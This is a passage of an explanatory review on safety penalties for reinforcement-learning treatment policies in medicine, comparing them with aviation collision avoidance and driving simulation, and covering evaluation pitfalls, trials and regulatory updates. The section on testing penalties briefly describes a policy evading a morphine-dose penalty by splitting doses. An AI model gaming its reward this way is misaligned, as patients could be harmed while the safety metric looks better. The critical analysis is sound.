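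The background cars first learn to threaten the automated car, then the automated car learns to cope with them, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to keep the situations difficult but escapable, because the automated car learns nothing from a situation it cannot escape. The background cars produced gentler impacts than those in a version where both sides trained at the same time. These impacts were still collisions, so some of these "near misses" would not count as near misses in medicine.

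This approach suits medical systems that check text. A program can take a correct methotrexate direction, change "weekly" to "daily", and correctly label the result as an error. Generating a near miss for a treatment policy is much harder, because the program has to predict how a patient would respond to a dose that doctors may never have given.

### What medicine can copy

The table compares usual practice in the three fields. The driving column describes the research above, which may differ from what car companies do.

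| | Aircraft | Automated driving research | Treatment policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised event | Aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | Collision, leaving the road or getting too close | Death, an abnormal measurement or a hazard named by experts |
| How often designers see it | Rarely in flight, as often as they like in simulation | Crashes rarely, close approaches often | Deaths fairly often in intensive care, most specific drug harms rarely |
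| Trusted simulator | Yes, based on radar data and checked in flight | Useful for research, with simplified traffic | For a few conditions, such as type 1 diabetes |
| Who sets the costs | Developers, with regulators, manufacturers and pilots | Usually the researchers | Usually the researchers, sometimes with clinicians |
| How they test the result | Simulation, scripted flights, ordinary flights and later monitoring | Mostly simulation | Mostly estimates from past records |

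The easiest practice to copy is automatic recording. Every time TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts that instruction and details of the other aircraft, and regulators and researchers collect these messages. A hospital could log every recommendation its system makes, whether the doctor followed it, and the patient's condition at the time. The log would include the uneventful cases missing from incident reports, and it would not depend on staff having time to file a report.

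Hospitals could also define more near misses by measurement. A monitor can detect a breathing rate that stays below a set level for two minutes after a dose of morphine, whether or not anyone thinks the event worth reporting. Choosing a level that suits every patient is difficult. Aviation has a mild version of this problem, since researchers have proposed smaller near-miss distances for small drones. Patients vary far more than aircraft, as the debate over blood-pressure targets in sepsis shows.

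ACAS X designers tune penalties by checking how many near misses, alerts and reversals each set produces, and by consulting the people the system will affect. This method is also worth copying for hospital systems that alert nurses, where hospitals can count alerts and complications directly. Cone's results suggest training each version several times, because one good run may be luck.

The small penalty for acting is harder to transfer to medicine, because an unnecessary drug can injure a patient, while an unnecessary climb is a nuisance. Reversals also differ, since a pilot told to climb and then descend may lose precious seconds, but a doctor may be right to stop an antibiotic after a new test result.

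ACAS X also depends on a compact description of the problem, and few illnesses can be described so compactly. Even for aircraft, the grid that Katz and Kochenderfer's team used for speed instructions has seven variables and about 16 billion states. Twenty patient measurements with only ten levels each would give 10²⁰ states. Grouping patients, as the AI Clinician does, reduces the number of states but loses detail.

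The most important difference is that aviation engineers know from physics and flight tests what a climb does to an aircraft, while medical designers often have to estimate what a drug does from records distorted by confounding by indication. A simulator built from those records would reproduce the bias, and running it a million times would make its estimates look more precise without correcting them. An aircraft encounter is also over within about a minute, so engineers can quickly compare a prediction with the outcome, whereas the harm from a drug may appear months later, after several other treatments.

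### The case of insulin

Insulin dosing is the best counterexample to this pessimism, because designers can tune its penalties much as engineers tuned ACAS X. A sensor can measure glucose every few minutes, most of insulin's effect appears within hours, and researchers already train and test controllers on simulated patients with diabetes. A designer can try several penalties for low glucose, count the severe lows and the hours of high glucose that each produces, and discard the dangerous versions before involving real patients.

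Supporters of this approach could add that aviation's simulators took decades to become trusted. Engineers were building encounter models from radar data in the 1980s and have updated them since. Hospitals now have continuous measurements for many patients, and randomised trials can provide estimates of treatment effects where ordinary records distort them. Simulators like those for insulin dosing could be built for other conditions in which the response to treatment is fast and measurable.

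But training in a simulator does not guarantee a good policy. Sarkar's learned controller failed more often than conventional insulin treatment, even in simulated patients. A policy can also learn the simulator's faults. In the overtaking tests by Li, Kooij and Spaan, other cars changed lanes instantly and without signalling, which made some collisions very hard to avoid. Similarly, a controller trained in an insulin simulator that left out fever or exercise could learn to dose badly on the days when patients most need help.

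A simulator also can't be used to determine how bad each outcome is. Published reward functions for insulin dosing differ widely in how heavily they penalize very low glucose, although their designers all had access to the same physiology. Simulations can show how many extra hours of high glucose it takes to prevent one episode of severe low glucose. Patients and doctors still have to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile, as pilots and regulators did for alerts.

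## Testing whether penalties reduce harm

After adding a penalty, a designer can easily check whether the system chooses the penalised action less often. This shows whether the penalty changed the system's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that patients are safer, because the system was trained to avoid that specific action. For example, if a designer penalises single morphine doses above 10 mg, the system could avoid the penalty by recommending two 8 mg doses half an hour apart, which may be more dangerous than one 11 mg dose.

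Festor and colleagues reported a 12% reduction in unsafe choices for the retrained AI Clinician, but they used the same four scenarios to set the penalty and to judge the result, and they counted the choices in the training data.

Estimated outcomes are predictions, from old records or a simulator, of how patients would fare under the policy. They are closer to what matters than the number of penalised choices. Observed outcomes are what happens to patients whose doctors use the policy. The three measures can disagree. For example, adding penalties might halve the number of penalised choices a morphine policy makes and lower its estimated complication rate, yet leave the observed rate unchanged because doctors were already rejecting the most dangerous recommendations.

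### Estimating outcomes from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating from records of other people's decisions how well a new policy would have done. One method reweights the records so that patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have acted count for more. The weight of a record is the product, over all its decisions, of

probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment ÷ probability that clinicians chose it

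Suppose doctors choose between a low and a high dose ten times during a stay, with a 50% probability of choosing either dose each time, and the new policy always chooses the low dose. A record counts only if the doctors chose the low dose all ten times, which happens in one stay in 1,024. Among 10,000 records, about ten match, and each has a weight of 1,024. If one of those ten patients had a complication, the estimated complication rate under the new policy is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%.

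Fewer records match the policy when stays are longer. A 72-hour stay in four-hour blocks has 18 decisions, so if doctors agreed with the policy 50% of the time, only one record in 262,144 would match throughout. At 90% agreement, about 15% would. Policies that resemble usual care are therefore the easiest to evaluate, and a penalty's effect is harder to estimate if it changes treatment substantially.

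Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for whole matching records by learning the value of one step at a time. For each recorded step, a program adjusts its estimate Q for treatment *a* in state *s* towards

r + γ × Q(s′, the new policy's choice in s′)

Here *r* is the recorded reward and *s′* is the patient's next recorded state. For example, if a dose carries a 1-point penalty and the program estimates the value of the policy's next choice at 60, the estimate for the dose moves towards 59, ignoring the discount. This lets the program combine steps from different patients. But if no doctor made that next choice in that state, the 60 is an extrapolation, and any error in it carries over into the estimates for earlier steps. Both methods can also attribute the effects of illness to treatment when the records omit the doctors' reasons.

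Frost and Harris describe off-policy evaluation as the de facto standard for judging the safety of these systems, but warn that it may hide poor behaviour. When they applied fitted Q-evaluation to insulin records from intensive care, the estimates for the doctors' own decisions closely matched the recorded results. The learned policies had higher estimates, but nobody could check these against recorded results because no patient had been treated under those policies.

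A simulator does allow that check. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) created eight imaginary diseases with 16 possible treatments and simulated 131,072 patient histories for each disease. They trained policies on these histories, estimated their performance with five off-policy methods, and then ran each policy on 1,000 new episodes. Several of the methods predicted performance poorly, and Hargrave and colleagues conclude that they cannot be trusted to do so in this kind of long-term care. Ordinary hospital records would probably be harder to use, because these histories came from a simulated randomised trial and had no confounding by indication.

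### Scores from different reward functions

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's value depends on the reward function. The AI Clinician's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, but that fall reflects changes in both treatment and scoring, because only the second reward included the 30-point penalty. A policy that made one penalised choice for every three patients would lose about 10 points under the new reward even if it treated every patient the same way as before.

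The scores are also hard to read as survival rates. Ignoring any discount, if survival is worth 100 and death −100, a score of 99.5 would mean that 99.75% of patients survived, which is not believable for sepsis in intensive care. The clinicians' score of zero would mean that half of their patients died.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses a reward that gives 0.2 points for a glucose reading between 140 and 180 mg/dL and subtracts 0.001 times the square of the insulin dose. A 10-unit dose followed by a reading of 150 mg/dL scores 0.1 with the dose penalty and 0.2 without it, even though the patient's treatment and glucose are the same in both cases.

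A designer can avoid this confusion by scoring both policies under both reward functions. Reporting deaths, complications and penalised choices separately is better still, because the total score can improve even when harm increases. According to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EpiCare gives 64 points for remission and subtracts 64 for an adverse event. Even with a penalty that large, Hargrave and colleagues found that one algorithm earned a higher total than another while causing more adverse events.

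Published studies often lack such comparisons. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) criticises the field for inconsistent evaluation measures and for leaving out simple baselines. One useful baseline for a penalty would be the original policy with a fixed rule that blocks the penalised action. If that version does as well as the retrained policy, the hospital may not need the retrained one.

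### How time blocks can mislead

The way designers prepare the records can make a harmful policy look good. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied the practice of grouping records into equal time blocks. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, 43 used data prepared this way. The AI Clinician and the sepsis study of dead-ends both used four-hour blocks.

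Suppose a patient's glucose falls to 50 mg/dL at 2:10 and a nurse stops the insulin at 2:18. If the data are grouped into time blocks and one starts at 2:00, both events fall in the same block. The program would treat the previous block's average glucose as the reason for stopping the insulin and the reading of 50 as the result, so a penalty for low glucose would count against the decision to stop. If the same block also included a reading of 190, the average would be 120 and the data would no longer show the low reading.

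Such reversals were common when Frost and colleagues grouped the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin. Doctors and nurses had typically reduced or stopped insulin within eight minutes of a low blood-sugar reading, and raised it within 14 minutes of a high one. Grouping made more than 70% of these responses appear to come before the readings that prompted them.

To see whether this affected safety, Frost and colleagues ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of some animal studies. They used 18 patients for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. Decisions came at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. A moderately good policy stood in for the doctor and produced the training records. The researchers used these records in their original form, split into ten-minute steps, or grouped into two-hour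 or four-hour blocks.

They trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each. One only imitated the simulated doctor. The other two tried to improve on the doctor's score, which included a 10,000-point penalty if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600. Policies trained on four-hour blocks always did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. The imitation policies trained on grouped records let glucose cross one of those limits in nearly every episode.

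Fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped records predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved in the simulator, so it did not reveal the problem. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate for the two algorithms that tried to improve on the doctor.

These results may overstate the damage in real hospitals. The simulated intervals were random, whereas clinicians usually return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Frost and colleagues also acknowledge that their simple simulation may be unusually sensitive to lost information, and they did not test sepsis treatment. Still, a designer who evaluates a penalty on grouped records should repeat the test with the original timing.

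### Whether safety holds for other patients

A policy can meet a safety limit in training and exceed it with new patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms that limit or penalise a safety cost. The tests covered type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump, in simulated children, adolescents and adults. Each policy learned from one patient in one-day episodes. The researchers then tested it on nine other patients from the same group in seven-day episodes.

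The targets were glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and an average risk score below 5, calculated with the same risk function as in Sarkar's insulin controller. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on new patients.

| | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 | 83–89% | 74–78% |
| Average risk score | 3.3–4.8 | 5.7–6.6 |

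The eighth algorithm did badly on both groups, keeping glucose in range less than 40% of the time. Training on one patient is a severe test, and policies trained on many patients might lose less performance. But a hospital that trains a policy mostly on one kind of patient could have the same problem. A penalty strong enough for those patients may be too weak for patients who are more sensitive to insulin.

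Kwon and colleagues also tried correcting the policies as they ran. Their filter predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to each likely dose and lowers the probability of choosing doses predicted to be dangerous. Time in range changed by −0.2 to +8.1 percentage points in type 1 diabetes, and rose by 2.0 to 14.2 points in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Without a pump, it rose by 0.7 to 11.8 points, but glucose became more variable under three of the eight algorithms.

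The filter penalizes doses it marks as dangerous, but they can still be chosen. Kwon and colleagues switch off the filter's predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there led to repeated overcorrection. That range includes readings below their safety limit of 70. They warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the predictions wrong, and that the method still needs testing with real patients.

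### What a bedside trial should measure

Few treatment policies have reached that stage. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied only on old records and two used a simulator. The other three included prospective trials with people. These trials concerned insulin, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery.

The insulin trial reported in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treated 16 hospital patients for five days. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the system's recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), while the share of time spent with low glucose barely changed, from 1.2% on the first day to 1.3% on the last. No patient had a severe low, but with only 16 patients the true risk could be as high as about 17%. The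 trial had no control group, so regular hospital meals and close attention may explain some of the improvement.

Limited searches in 2026 found no prospective trial that compared a policy trained with safety penalties against an otherwise identical policy trained without them. Such a trial would be the most direct test of a penalty, but an ethics committee might object to using the version that its designers consider less safe. A hospital could instead compare the penalised policy with usual care, which would show whether the whole system helps but not how much the penalty contributes.

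For a morphine policy, the trial would have to count untreated pain as well as breathing complications and deaths, because a policy can prevent complications by giving too little morphine. It should also record every recommendation that doctors reject. If they reject the dangerous ones, the trial measures the safety of doctors and software together, and the result may not hold on a ward where doctors have less time to check the recommendations.

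Such a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the complication rate from 2% to 1%. A shorter trial could measure more frequent events, such as a breathing rate below a set level, but it would leave some doubt about the policy's effect on serious harm.

Reviewers independent of the system's developers should find the harms by reading patients' charts, because incident reports miss most harm and a new system can change how much staff report. Suppose the system reduces the number of patients harmed from 40 to 30 in 1,000, but training staff to use it encourages them to report 40% of harms instead of 20%. Reports would rise from 8 to 12, although harm fell by a quarter.

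If the designer also based the penalties on incident reports, counting those reports would repeat the mistake of judging the system by the number it was trained to lower. Chart reviewers often disagree, so two should judge each case separately, using definitions fixed before the trial. They should not know which group the patient was in.

### Correcting a penalty after deployment

Once doctors start following a system, its penalties affect the data available for the next version. Suppose a hospital has recorded two complications in 40 uses of a drug, an estimated risk of 5%, but the true risk is 1%. If doctors kept using the drug 400 times a year, they would typically see four more complications in the next year, and the combined estimate would fall to 6 ÷ 440, or 1.4%. If a penalty cuts its use to ten times a year, they will probably see no more complications in that year, and the estimate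 will fall only to 2 ÷ 50, or 4%, so the mistaken penalty could last for many years.

The few remaining uses may also be misleading. Doctors would probably reserve the drug for patients who had no alternative, and if those patients were sicker, their complications would make the penalty look justified. Off-policy evaluation would help little, because few new records would match a policy that used the drug more. A penalty that is too small is easier to correct because doctors keep using the drug and its harms continue to appear, but patients are harmed in the meantime.

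The opposite mistake is to remove a penalty that works. If the system stops recommending a dangerous dose, reports about that dose will fall, and retraining only on recent reports could remove the penalty. The designer should keep the older records and the reason for each penalty. When clinicians consider two drugs equally suitable, the hospital could also randomise patients between them, with ethical approval and the patients' consent, to keep collecting evidence about both.

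Under guidance that the US FDA finalised in December 2024, a company seeking authorisation for AI software that counts as a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" for future updates. The plan should describe the intended changes, assess their benefits and risks, and include a protocol for making and testing them. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must reach, and how the company will release the update. After the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes may need a new submission.

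Such a plan could list which penalty values may change and within what range. It could also require new evidence from trials or chart review before each change, including evidence that could lower a penalty on a drug doctors now rarely use.
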